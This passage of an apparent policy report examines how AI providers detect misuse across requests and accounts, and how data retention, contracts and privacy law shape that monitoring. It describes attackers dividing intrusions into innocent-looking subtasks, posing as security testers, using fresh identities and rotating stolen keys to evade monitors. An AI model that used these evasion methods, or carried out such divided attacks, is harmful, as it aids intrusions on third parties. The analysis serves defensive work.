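| 20 | 22,400 to a million | 2.2% | 1.65 to a million |
| 25 | 274,000 to a million | 21% | 1.65 to a million |
| 28 | 1.23 to 1 | 55% | 1.65 to a million |
| 30 | 3.35 to 1 | 77% | 1.65 to a million |

The 28th request is no more suspicious than the first. It takes the odds past even only because the monitor still has the result of the previous 27. If the provider deletes everything after each request, the count goes back to the start, and the account could send a thousand such requests without ever looking worse than it did after one. (Even odds are also a poor reason to ban anybody, since nearly half of the accounts at that level would be innocent. They are a good reason to investigate.)

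But the monitor needs only one number, the current odds, and not the text of the 27 earlier requests. The natural logarithm of the odds starts at −13.8, rises by 0.5 with each suspicious request, and passes zero, which means even odds, at the 28th. A provider could store that number for each account and delete every prompt, and in this example it would reach the same answer as if it had kept them. Something like this is possible even under zero data retention, since Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for customers with such agreements.

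The figure of 28 counts only the requests with the suspicious feature. Each request without it is weak evidence of innocence and multiplies the odds that the account is harmful by 0.67/0.80, or about 0.84. If a third of a harmful account's requests show the feature, it would take roughly 300 requests, on average, to reach even odds. That is still feasible because an agent can send hundreds of requests in one job.

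### When the requests are not independent

The multiplication assumes that an account's requests are independent once you know whether the account is harmful, but real requests often aren't. The patching agent resends its conversation, so a single suspicious line from a log file could appear in 28 consecutive requests. The repeats add no evidence, so the correct odds are still 1.65 to a million, but a monitor that treats the requests as independent would report a 55% chance that the bank is harmful. If the 28 requests were seven tasks, each sent four times, the correct odds would be about 33 to a million. This mistake would affect security teams most, because their ordinary work produces long runs of similar requests. To avoid it, the monitor has to keep a record of what it has already counted.

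The assumption can also fail in the opposite direction. Two tasks may each be ordinary, so each multiplies the odds by 1 and the running score stays the same, even though very few innocent accounts ask for both. Isak and Dressman object to single scores on these grounds. They argue that nobody can know in advance which harmless-looking piece will matter, so the monitor has to keep a record of which pieces an account has obtained.

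In a test in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a cumulative monitor performed badly when the individual messages contained little evidence. It raised an alarm in 12.1% of the conversations in which an attack succeeded and in 15.1% of the clean ones, so its alarms did not help identify successful attacks.

Counting also requires the provider to know which requests belong together. If 28 requests come from 28 accounts that it cannot connect, the odds for each account are only 1.65 to a million. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an attacker can keep using fresh identities and retrying, no monitor that works from request records alone can reliably stop a divided attack without blocking many innocent requests.

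### What Anthropic's threat reports show

Real attackers do divide their work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The group's software split each attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, gave them to separate Claude agents and collected the results. The operators also told Claude that they worked for genuine security firms and were doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

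Anthropic's only explanation of how it noticed the campaign is that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". This supports monitoring across requests, but not necessarily storing prompts. At its peak the campaign involved thousands of requests, several per second, and a provider can measure that from timestamps alone. Pace is a crude signal, though, because the bank's sub-agents might also send several requests per second while patching 39 machines. Anthropic doesn't specify whether pace or content led to the detection, or how long the group had been at work by then.

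Anthropic's response is better evidence for keeping content. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations. It probably could not have worked out whom to warn without some record of what the group had asked Claude to do.

Anthropic's next large case is less informative about detection. It appears in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted roughly 50 organisations in education, energy, finance, healthcare and other sectors, as well as several governments. They took students' personal data from an education-technology company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

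The attackers ran several lines of work in parallel, with a lead agent dividing tasks among many sub-agents. They saved their target lists and progress so that each session could resume where the last had ended. A provider that deletes each request would have had no such record of the campaign. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring to find related activity. But it didn't explain in its report on the case how it first noticed the group, so the case is an example of the kind of pattern that cross-request monitoring looks for, but not evidence that such monitoring found it.

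The same publication has the clearest examples of stolen credentials. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took an AI key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A single French-speaking activist targeted European political parties, media and think-tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The activist's software rotated among the keys so that its traffic blended in with the owners' own. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist gained internal access to at least 14.

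Three weeks and a month are long periods for a thief to go undisturbed. They suggest that neither Anthropic nor the owners of the keys were comparing current use with past use very effectively. An owner that checked its usage against its scheduled jobs might have noticed the theft within days, which is an argument for giving deployers part of this work.

Some detections begin outside the company. Anthropic found an influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project. In such cases, retained records help with the investigation rather than the initial detection, because an investigator who receives a tip about last month's activity can search only what the provider has kept.

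These cases also don't test the 30-day retention that Anthropic introduced in June 2026 for its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, except in one case involving the stronger models, where someone used a model's outputs to train another model.

### Experiments with and without history

Researchers can test the same attacks against a monitor that sees earlier requests and one that doesn't, a comparison that threat reports can't provide. The studies differ in how much history the monitor sees, which determines what a provider would have to store to get the same benefit.

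#### Within one conversation

The least demanding way to look beyond a single request is to check the whole current conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work for *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, including some in which the user divides a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps. Each monitor could flag at most 10% of the harmless transcripts. On the divided tasks, a monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful transcripts, and one that read the whole conversation caught 96%.

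Prompt injection reversed this result. The monitor that read the full conversation did little better than guessing, while the one that read a single message did well. This is probably because the first monitor was judging everything in the conversation, and the injected instruction is there whether or not the agent obeys it. The researchers then had a monitor read the full history but judge only what the agent was currently doing. It caught 94% of the divided tasks and 99.7% of the injections. Giving a monitor more text can therefore make it less accurate unless it is also told what to judge.

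*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that monitors caught malicious computer tasks less often than ordinary malicious prompts, probably because one low-level action gives little context. Summarising many steps for the monitor improved the results.

Throughout the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, monitors often raised alarms at the wrong time. On divided tasks, even the best monitor raised its first alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal in only about half of the harmful transcripts. Most of the other alarms came too early, before the agent had done anything harmful. The test is also synthetic, with one model writing all the agents' messages and simulating all the tools. Each attack takes place in one conversation, which the agent's software usually resends with each request, so a provider could get much of this improvement without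 storing anything between requests.

#### Across one user's sessions

When a harmful task is spread over separate sessions, someone has to keep a record of the earlier prompts to detect it. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) gave a monitor up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, chosen from a history of 10 to 400. They scored the monitor by how often it ranked a harmful case above a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A large general-purpose model scored 0.71 when it judged single prompts and 0.86 when it judged users. A smaller model that the researchers had trained specifically on such attacks improved only from 0.76 to 0.79.

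Keeping the most suspicious prompts worked better than keeping the most recent ones, because harmless requests could not push the suspicious ones out. But large numbers of harmless requests still caused more false alarms. The test also assumed that the provider could trace each prompt to one user.

Isak and Dressman measured a larger gain when they ran three detectors on 336 scenarios. The detector that judged each session separately caught only 44.6% of the attacks, though 96% of its alarms were correct. One that chose the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions caught 72%. Their own detector, Magnet, caught 75%, and its alarms were about as reliable as those of the other two.

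Magnet stores little more than a checklist for each user. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's output and marks which components it contains. The detector adds these marks to the user's checklist and raises an alarm when the checklist covers enough of any one attack. A component that appears 28 times is marked only once, so repeats don't inflate the result as they would a running score. The checklist also catches two components that are harmless separately but complete a list together, which a running score would miss.

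So a provider could in principle delete the conversations and keep the checklist. But the checklist contains only what the experts thought to include. If they add a new kind of attack in October, the detector cannot find it in conversations that the provider deleted in September. Isak and Dressman also tested only two kinds of harm and assumed that an attacker would stay on one account.

#### Across accounts

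Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, dropped that last assumption. In their system, an ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then groups the request with similar ones from other accounts and keeps the most suspicious examples in each group. If a group has enough evidence, a second language model reads those examples together and decides whether they belong to one campaign. Most requests never reach this stage, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

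The researchers mixed attacks on cybersecurity exercises into ordinary traffic from coding and web agents. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the cross-account monitor caught 65.8% of the campaigns while wrongly refusing 1.47% of the harmless conversations. At the same rate of wrong refusals, the ordinary monitor caught 55%. To catch 85% of the campaigns, the cross-account monitor had to refuse 4.3% of the harmless conversations, and the ordinary one about 9%.

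Six testers who knew fully how the system worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. They found weaknesses, which the researchers used to improve it. The testing also showed that the monitor unexpectedly flagged attackers more often as related attempts accumulated, since people who try to jailbreak a model tend to reuse variations of the same attack, even after switching accounts.

An improvement of 11 percentage points is useful but modest. The test traffic was also much easier than real traffic. It had 100 harmless requests for every harmful one, while the arithmetic above assumed a million. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as the harmless traffic grows very large.

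### How much can real-time classifiers do alone?

A good real-time classifier may make some of this machinery unnecessary. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Reflection AI, an AI developer. The classifier reads the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes each token, whereas a text monitor uses a second language model to read the text. With both kinds of monitor set to flag at most 5% of harmless agent runs, the classifier caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks of agent activity, and the text monitor caught 72.7%. In one test, running the classifier on an extra processor reduced the model's output speed by 0.6%.

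Only a company that runs the model can read its activations, so the bank could not build this classifier itself. But the classifier does not need stored prompts.

Brown and colleagues report that the ordinary monitor in the cross-account experiment caught essentially all attacks that took place within a single context, at a false-positive rate of 5% per session. If most misuse takes place within a single context, single-request checks could already be catching most of it, and the figures for divided attacks would apply only to a small remainder. Nobody outside the providers knows what proportion of misuse is divided.

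Still, 93.1% is a share of only the chunks that somebody had labelled as harmful, so it can't include an attack made of pieces that look harmless one at a time. A 5% false alarm rate could also mean 50,000 false alarms among a million harmless runs, and the cross-account monitor's 1.47% would mean 14,700 among a million harmless conversations. At either rate, the provider needs other evidence before it closes an account, and the account's history is an obvious source.

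It is much less clear how much retaining data adds in practice. Anthropic justifies it with examples such as repeated jailbreak attempts, state espionage and extortion. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* asserts that effective detection requires storing data for "a meaningful period of time". OpenAI makes a similar argument about risks that emerge over several interactions. These explanations are plausible and consistent with the arithmetic, but none gives the number of operations the company found only because it had kept the records.

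A provider could estimate that figure from its own files. It could take the operations it has already found, hide every record more than a day old, and count how many its systems would still catch. It could then repeat the test with a week of records, with 30 days, and with only the classifier scores. The academic experiments can't replace this test because they mostly compare some history with none, so a customer can't use them to judge whether 30 days of stored prompts would catch much more than a checklist or a running score.

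## What do contracts and privacy duties let the provider see and do?

A provider's right to do this monitoring depends first on its contract with the customer. A bank that buys access to a model directly from Anthropic or OpenAI accepts three documents drafted by the provider: commercial terms, a usage policy, and a data processing agreement, which governs how the provider handles personal data. A large bank may be able to negotiate changes, but such deals are private, so outsiders can compare only the standard terms.

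### The standard terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover suspension and liability, its *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) covers audits, and *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives its retention periods. The OpenAI documents are the May 2025 version of its services agreement, a documentation page on API data, and a data processing addendum (OpenAI, 2025) that took effect in January 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that summarises companies' terms, reports that OpenAI's newer business terms keep the 12-month liability cap and give similar grounds for suspension.

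| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Default retention on the API | Up to 30 days; up to 2 years for flagged content and 7 years for its classifier scores | Up to 30 days; longer if the law requires it or to protect the service or other people |
| Who may read content | For its strongest models, no staff by default; approved reviewers may read flagged content | No list of readers, but OpenAI may use content only to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse |
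| Grounds for suspension | A reasonable belief that the customer or a user is breaking the rules, or that the service is at risk | A legal requirement, a breach by the customer, or a security emergency |
| Deployer's duties | Answer reasonable questions about its identity and use; report a compromised account; keep its agents within the usage policy | Answer for all activity under its account; report unauthorised access |
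| Audit rights | Yearly audit reports; normally one audit a year, at the customer's expense | Yearly audit reports; where privacy law requires it, one audit a year at the customer's expense |
| Liability cap | The previous 12 months' fees, with exceptions | The previous 12 months' fees, with exceptions |

OpenAI and Anthropic can both check a customer's traffic for abuse without asking first. OpenAI's right to do this comes from its list of permitted uses, while Anthropic's is spread across several documents. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that its safeguards team monitors for violations. Its *Service Specific Terms* add an explicit right to keep and review whatever a customer sends to a Covered Model, Anthropic's term for a model capable enough to be subject to extra data-handling rules. That right overrides any zero-data-retention agreement, although Anthropic's *Covered Models* page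 describes a temporary exemption for some customers. The same page lists six Covered Models, all versions of Fable or Mythos.

For these models, Anthropic says its staff cannot read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them when, for example, an automated system flags something, and a log that they cannot alter records each access.

The terms also let Anthropic learn things its own records don't show. Customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information about how they use the service, so if the bank's patching agent looked like an intruder, Anthropic could ask to see the change ticket. The bank has no matching right. It must report a stolen login promptly, but neither provider's terms clearly oblige the provider to tell the bank that an agent on its account looks suspicious. Anthropic promises to report breaches of its own security within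 48 hours, but that promise doesn't cover the theft of an API key from the bank's server.

Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on Azure, disclosed more in its 2025 documentation. It notifies customers when it detects possible abuse and expects them to respond if they want to avoid an interruption. It also warns that detection may be less accurate for customers who have arranged for no human to review their traffic.

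Providers hold the deployer responsible for its agent but say little about how to supervise it. Under Anthropic's usage policy, the bank is responsible for whatever its agent does through tools, browsers and connected systems. If the bank uses Claude to recommend whether to approve a mortgage, a qualified person has to review the recommendation before anyone acts on it. Anthropic has no such rule for an agent that changes 40 production servers. These terms don't require the bank to keep process logs, but without logs it would struggle to show that its agent had acted properly.

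Suspension is the provider's main sanction, and Anthropic accepts no liability for the resulting losses. Under OpenAI's agreement, if one end user breaks the rules, OpenAI may ask the application vendor to suspend that user, and may do so itself if the vendor is slow. This step would suit a vendor with forty clients. In an emergency, OpenAI commits to keeping the suspension as narrow as it reasonably can.

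The two contracts also differ on warning victims. Once OpenAI has suspended a customer or ended its contract, it may share information about abusive content if reasonably necessary to protect a third party. Anthropic's confidentiality clause permits disclosure outside the company and its advisers when the law or a court requires it, but has no general exception for protecting third parties. If Anthropic found a business customer attacking a hospital, the clause would seem to stop it from sending the hospital the customer's prompts, though a warning that left them out would be easier to defend.

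The liability cap matters most after a leak. If the bank paid Anthropic $400,000 in a year and a leak of its prompts cost the bank $20 million, the bank could generally recover no more than $400,000. For beta features, Anthropic's limit is $1,000 or the year's fees, whichever is lower. But the caps don't apply to indemnities, which are promises to cover claims by third parties, and the customer indemnifies the provider for misuse. If the bank's agent attacks another company in breach of the usage policy and that company sues Anthropic, the bank may have to pay the whole judgment. That risk is probably a stronger reason for the bank to supervise its agent than any direct requirement in the terms.

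On a cloud host, the bank's contract with the host governs much of what the provider can see and do. Anthropic states in its terms that the technology it supplies to Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI gives it no access to customers' prompts there, except for Covered Models. For those, Anthropic may process the data "on Customer's behalf", and the customer must confirm this to the host. Amazon's current settings keep the content within AWS, so this clause permits more than happens on Bedrock.

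### Whose purpose does safety monitoring serve?

The phrase "on Customer's behalf" has a particular meaning in European data protection law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a *controller* decides why and how to process personal data. A *processor* handles the data for the controller and, under Article 28, may act only on the controller's documented instructions unless the law requires otherwise. The bank is the controller of its customers' records. Anthropic and OpenAI define themselves as processors for their business customers, and Google does the same in its cloud terms.

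This is clearly right for ordinary work. If the bank asks a model to summarise a complaint, the provider has no purpose of its own in reading the complaint. Safety monitoring is harder to classify, because the bank didn't ask for it and may itself be the suspect.

A provider can argue that monitoring is part of the service the bank bought. OpenAI treats the whole agreement as the customer's instructions, and the agreement allows it to use content to prevent abuse, so by signing, the bank has arguably instructed OpenAI to monitor it. However, the addendum itself never mentions safety monitoring and gives its purpose only as performing the services. Anthropic lists maintaining the "quality, security, and integrity" of its services as one of its uses of the data. The bank also benefits, since monitoring may catch a thief who is using its key. Although the provider wrote the terms, the European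 Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepts in its guidelines on controllers and processors that drafting the contract doesn't by itself make a supplier a controller.

But the roles depend on the facts, not on the label in the contract. Under Article 28(10), a processor that determines the purposes and means of some processing counts as the controller for it. Here the provider decides what counts as abuse, how long to keep prompts and who may read them. Under the Board's guidelines, only the controller may decide how long data is processed and who receives it. The bank can't opt out without the provider's approval, and the provider may use what it finds to close the bank's account. Anthropic also reserves the right to keep data after the contract ends, when it no longer provides the service, if it needs the data to combat harmful use.

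An earlier version of Anthropic's consumer privacy policy supports the same conclusion. It listed preventing and investigating abuse among the purposes for which Anthropic processes consumers' data as the controller. The same investigation seems to serve Anthropic's own purposes when the suspect has a business account, too.

The provider's role probably depends on what it is doing. A provider that runs an automated check to protect the bank's own account can plausibly call itself a processor. It looks much more like a controller when it investigates the bank, compares it with other customers, or keeps records that the bank wants deleted.

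If the provider is only a processor, the bank carries most of the legal burden. It needs a lawful basis for the monitoring, has to inform the people whose data appears in the prompts, and may have to defend a retention period it didn't choose. In return, it keeps some control, at least formally, because it can audit the provider, object to new subcontractors, and normally have its data deleted when the contract ends.

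Being a processor also limits how a provider can look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic promises not to combine one customer's personal data with another's unless privacy law permits it, and OpenAI makes a similar promise for data covered by California's privacy law. A provider probably doesn't break these promises by noticing the same malicious instruction in five companies' log files, because the instruction isn't personal data. It might break them by linking one engineer's email address across two companies' accounts.

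A provider that is a controller has more freedom and more duties. It needs its own lawful basis, most likely its "legitimate interests", which it has to weigh against the interests of the people concerned. Unless an exemption applies, it has to inform those people, including a mortgage applicant who has never heard of Anthropic but whose name appeared in an error message. Processing health data requires a further ground under Article 9. The bank would also need a lawful basis for disclosing personal data to a company that uses it for its own purposes.

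The GDPR may hardly matter for the patching agent, because server names and software versions usually aren't personal data, although usernames in a log are. But a list of the bank's unpatched servers is among its most sensitive documents, and the contract is the list's main protection at the provider.

### Why deployers resist

Many deployers must keep other people's information confidential. A law firm's communications with its clients are privileged, so an opponent in court cannot normally demand them, but disclosing them to an outsider can destroy that protection. Law firms routinely use outside suppliers, and this usually doesn't threaten the privilege if the supplier only processes the text under a duty of confidentiality. The firm's position is weaker if the supplier's staff are allowed to read the text for the supplier's own purposes.

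HIPAA, the American health privacy law, requires a hospital to sign a special agreement with a supplier before the supplier handles patient records for it. OpenAI forbids customers from submitting such records unless they have signed its healthcare addendum. Anthropic has its own agreement for health data, which allows Covered Models only in certain configurations. A hospital with a valid provider contract may therefore still be unable to use the newest model in the way it wants.

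Banks must keep their customers' information confidential, and their regulators want to inspect their suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires a bank's contracts for technology that supports critical functions to include extensive rights of access, inspection and audit. One audit a year on terms the provider has agreed to may not meet that requirement. Anthropic's standard addendum allows more frequent audits only when there are signs of non-compliance or a data protection regulator requires one, so a request from a banking regulator would not be enough.

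A more practical worry is that someone could steal the bank's trade secrets from the provider. The law protects trade secrets only if their owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. Sending them to a supplier under a confidentiality clause would normally count as reasonable, but the clause doesn't prevent theft. Thirty days of an agent's prompts can reveal much of the bank's network, and someone who broke into the provider's storage might find similar information about thousands of companies. So even if the provider never misuses the data, the bank has to assess the provider's security and plan for breaches there.

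The bank's contracts with its corporate clients may also list every supplier that handles the client's data, or forbid storage outside the bank. Both providers require the bank to guarantee that it has the right to submit everything it submits, so a mistake may put it in breach of its agreements with both the client and the provider. The provider's terms can also change. Anthropic can revise its commercial terms on 30 days' notice and can designate each new model as a Covered Model. Moving to a newer model may therefore require the bank's legal department to reopen hundreds of client contracts.

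### The fear that providers learn from the work

Deployers also worry about what the provider will do with their know-how. Forlini (2026) reports in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* that some executives expect their methods to leak to competitors through the models, or the providers to build rival products. An anonymous adviser whose firm works closely with Anthropic said many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" when Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule for Fable and Mythos in June 2026.

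A month later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that companies pay for a model and then also have to reveal their knowledge to make it useful. Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, gave a similar warning. Both have a commercial interest in the issue, since their companies sell AI products to the same corporate customers.

The providers reply that they don't train their models on business customers' data without permission, and they promise this in their contracts as well as publicly. Anthropic may not train models on customer content unless it is fine-tuning a custom model for that customer or the customer has joined an optional sharing programme. OpenAI has not trained on API data by default since March 2023. Its services agreement also bars it from using content to "develop or improve the Services", which covers more than training, unless the customer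 explicitly agrees. Anthropic's confidentiality clause has a similar effect because it allows Anthropic to use customer content only to exercise its rights and carry out its obligations under the contract.

If the providers keep these promises, most of what the executives fear can't happen. Security experts told Forlini that providers may still have subtler ways to learn how customers operate. For instance, a reviewer who reads a clever idea in a flagged prompt can't unlearn it, and usage statistics might show which kinds of work are worth building a product for. Anthropic says it may anonymise an organisation's data for research or statistics where the contract permits.

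Verification is the weak point, because an auditor can check who had access to a database but would find it much harder to establish what influenced a decision about a new product. When the provider retains data for longer, customers have to trust it with more material, although the promise not to train on that material is no weaker.

Some companies are responding by considering models they can run themselves. Rob Gregory, the security chief at the cybersecurity adviser Optiv, described this to Forlini as trading control for responsibility. It also has a downside for safety that the customer may not consider, because a retention rule strict enough to drive customers away could leave the provider seeing less than before.

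### When a court or a government steps in

A court order can prevent a provider from honouring its deletion terms. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the logs as possible evidence. The order covered conversations that ChatGPT users had deleted and API traffic that OpenAI would normally have erased within 30 days. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention.

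OpenAI's terms allowed this because the 30-day limit has an exception for legal requirements. But businesses that had counted on deletion had their prompts kept for a lawsuit they weren't part of. The case gave deployers a concrete argument for zero retention even if they trusted the provider, because a court can't order a company to preserve text it never stored.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, though it had to keep the logs it had already saved. The dispute over other ChatGPT records continued, and in January 2026 district judge Sidney Stein upheld an order that OpenAI give the publishers 20 million de-identified conversations.

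The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about control of the model rather than stored data. Anthropic's usage policy lets it tailor restrictions for government customers if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that the government considers a danger to its systems.

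Federal courts have split on the designations. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

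A provider needs some of that ability so that it can limit misuse by retraining a model, tightening a classifier or cutting off an account. A bank might well want its provider to use those powers against a thief with a stolen key, but not want its own agent to lose access to the model halfway through patching 40 servers because a classifier wrongly flagged it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month. The ruling against Anthropic still stood in mid-November.

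## What monitoring is left under zero data retention?

Banks, hospitals and law firms want zero data retention (ZDR) because a provider can't leak prompts or hand them to a court if it doesn't store them. But deletion removes most of what the provider would need to investigate an attack. For this reason, Anthropic stopped offering ZDR on its strongest models in June 2026, though by September it had restored it for some customers.

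### What the promise covers

OpenAI offers zero data retention to eligible API customers, and its staff can't review their content. According to its 2025 documentation, OpenAI must approve each customer, and zero data retention doesn't cover features that need to store data, such as uploaded files and batch jobs. Even for these customers, OpenAI keeps any image that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, and a person reviews it, because American law requires providers to report apparent cases.

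Anthropic also decides which business customers qualify for zero data retention. The arrangement covers the API and products that run on the customer's API key, including Claude Code. Unless Anthropic agrees otherwise, the arrangement excludes beta products, the Workbench (a web page for trying out prompts) and the Claude apps that employees sign in to.

Even on the API, some features store data despite the zero-retention agreement. If the patching agent uploads a list of unpatched servers through Anthropic's Files API, Anthropic keeps the file until the bank deletes it. If the bank uses structured outputs, which force the model's answers into a fixed format, Anthropic may store the format for up to 24 hours, but not the answers. An engineer could therefore cause Anthropic to retain data by changing a few lines of code, without any change to the contract.

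Anthropic's exceptions are also broader than OpenAI's. Anthropic may store content where it needs to comply with the law or "combat misuse", and its description of ZDR doesn't limit how much it may keep for that purpose or for how long.

Bedrock customers choose a retention mode. In "none" mode, AWS writes no prompts or responses to durable storage and shares none with the model's provider. If the bank's software then calls a model that requires retention, Bedrock rejects the request. The bank can also forbid its engineers to choose any other mode. The setting applies to a single Region (a group of Amazon data centres), so the bank has to set it separately in each Region it uses.

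Google's scheme for its own Gemini models worked differently in 2025, though Google may have changed it since. According to its cloud documentation, Google might log prompts to look for abuse, but only for customers without an invoiced billing account, and those customers could ask for an exemption. Google also held inputs and outputs in memory for up to 24 hours by default, but customers could turn this off. If the model used Google Search to support its answer, Google kept the prompt and the answer for 30 days, and customers couldn't turn that off.

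### Which of the five steps survive

ZDR restricts storage, so it doesn't affect checks that a provider runs while processing a request. Real-time classifiers can still block requests. On Bedrock, for example, if a classifier judges a prompt to Claude Fable 5 harmful in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, as AWS explained when it launched the model. This fallback requires no record of earlier requests.

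Anthropic also still has its classifier results. Any provider has to bill its customers, so it presumably still knows which API key sent each request, when, and how much text the request contained.

| Step | Provider with 30 days of content | Provider under ZDR | Bank, for its own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Prompts, responses, scores, account records | Account records and, at Anthropic, classifier results | Whatever it chooses to log |
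| Detect | Within and across requests | Within each request; across requests only from scores and counts | Across its own systems |
| Investigate | Approved staff read flagged content | Little, unless an exception applies or the customer shares its logs | Staff read the bank's logs |
| Stop | Block requests, suspend the account | The same | Refuse tool calls, withdraw passwords |
| Report | What happened, and perhaps to whom | Roughly what kind of activity, and when | What happened in its systems |

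The provider loses most at the third step. This is tolerable for the bank's own agent, because the bank can log the same conversation itself, but it is worse when a key is stolen. Suppose a thief copies the bank's key and uses it from a rented server. The bank's software never sent those requests, so the bank has no log of them, and the provider deletes their text. After a week, the provider's records might show 4,000 requests, most sent between two and five in the morning and 31 with a raised score for hacking. That would justify suspending the key and calling the bank, but it wouldn't identify the companies the thief attacked. The only full record would be on the thief's computer, unless the provider had saved some of the text under a misuse exception.

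ZDR also makes false alarms harder to clear. If a classifier flags patching as an intrusion, the provider's staff have no stored text to check, so the bank would have to show them its own logs. Companies that use ZDR therefore have an extra reason to keep good records.

### The rule of 9 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic required all prompts and outputs from both to be kept for 30 days, on its own service and on the cloud platforms that host them, and said it would apply the same rule to later Covered Models.

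Most customers would have noticed no change, because Anthropic already kept their prompts. The rule affected organisations that had ZDR, whether directly or through a cloud host. Anthropic says a customer that buys directly can turn on retention for one workspace (a subdivision of its account) and keep ZDR in the others. The bank could use Fable to patch servers and keep an older Claude model under ZDR for customer complaints.

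Anthropic's reason, which it had also given in its threat reports, was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In its launch text, as quoted on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, Anthropic promised not to use the data for training or for "any non-safety-related purpose". One commenter replied that with a coding agent, "all traffic" amounts to a company's entire codebase. Another objection was that Anthropic promised to delete the data after 30 days only "in almost all cases", which leaves it to decide the exceptions.

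The access controls were fairly strict at first. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, from June, stated that employees could see a conversation only if it had been flagged for "potential serious harm" or the customer had asked in writing. Approved reviewers would use tools that prevented copying and downloading.

By July, Anthropic had rewritten this passage. It had removed the word "serious" and the assurance about copying, and a flag for "potential harm" was now only an example of when a reviewer could read a conversation. Anthropic had also widened the exception to 30-day deletion. The exception used to cover data that was part of a safety investigation, but now covered data that its automated systems had flagged, which is a much lower bar. However, Anthropic still refers to a safety investigation on its separate page about Covered Models. Its practice may never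 have changed, but a cautious lawyer would have to plan for the wider exception.

### Refusals, and a rival's promise

Some large customers initially supported the rule. The security chiefs of Databricks, a data-analysis company, and Stripe, a payments company, endorsed it in Anthropic's announcement, which was reposted in the Hacker News thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*.

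Others refused to use the model. According to Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk*, Microsoft told its own employees the day after the launch not to use Fable 5 for work, even though Microsoft resells it. (Mentat is a curated news site, so its account is weak evidence of an internal instruction.) The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles that it keeps private, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it didn't want to expose the questions. The foundation's objection would stand even if Anthropic never misused the questions, because a test loses much of its value once its maker can't be sure who has a copy.

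In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic admitted that its decision to require data retention "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also expected "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*). It still considered retention essential against attacks that span multiple requests. Companies don't usually volunteer that a policy may drive customers away, so the admission is reasonable evidence that Anthropic believed its own safety argument, though not that the argument is right.

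About a week later, on 19 August, OpenAI promised to keep ZDR for its frontier models. Without naming Anthropic, it criticised "recent frontier-model deployments" that had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the Wall Street Journal saw the announcement as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers. Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers of OpenAI's alternative, although Databricks had endorsed Anthropic's retention rule in June.

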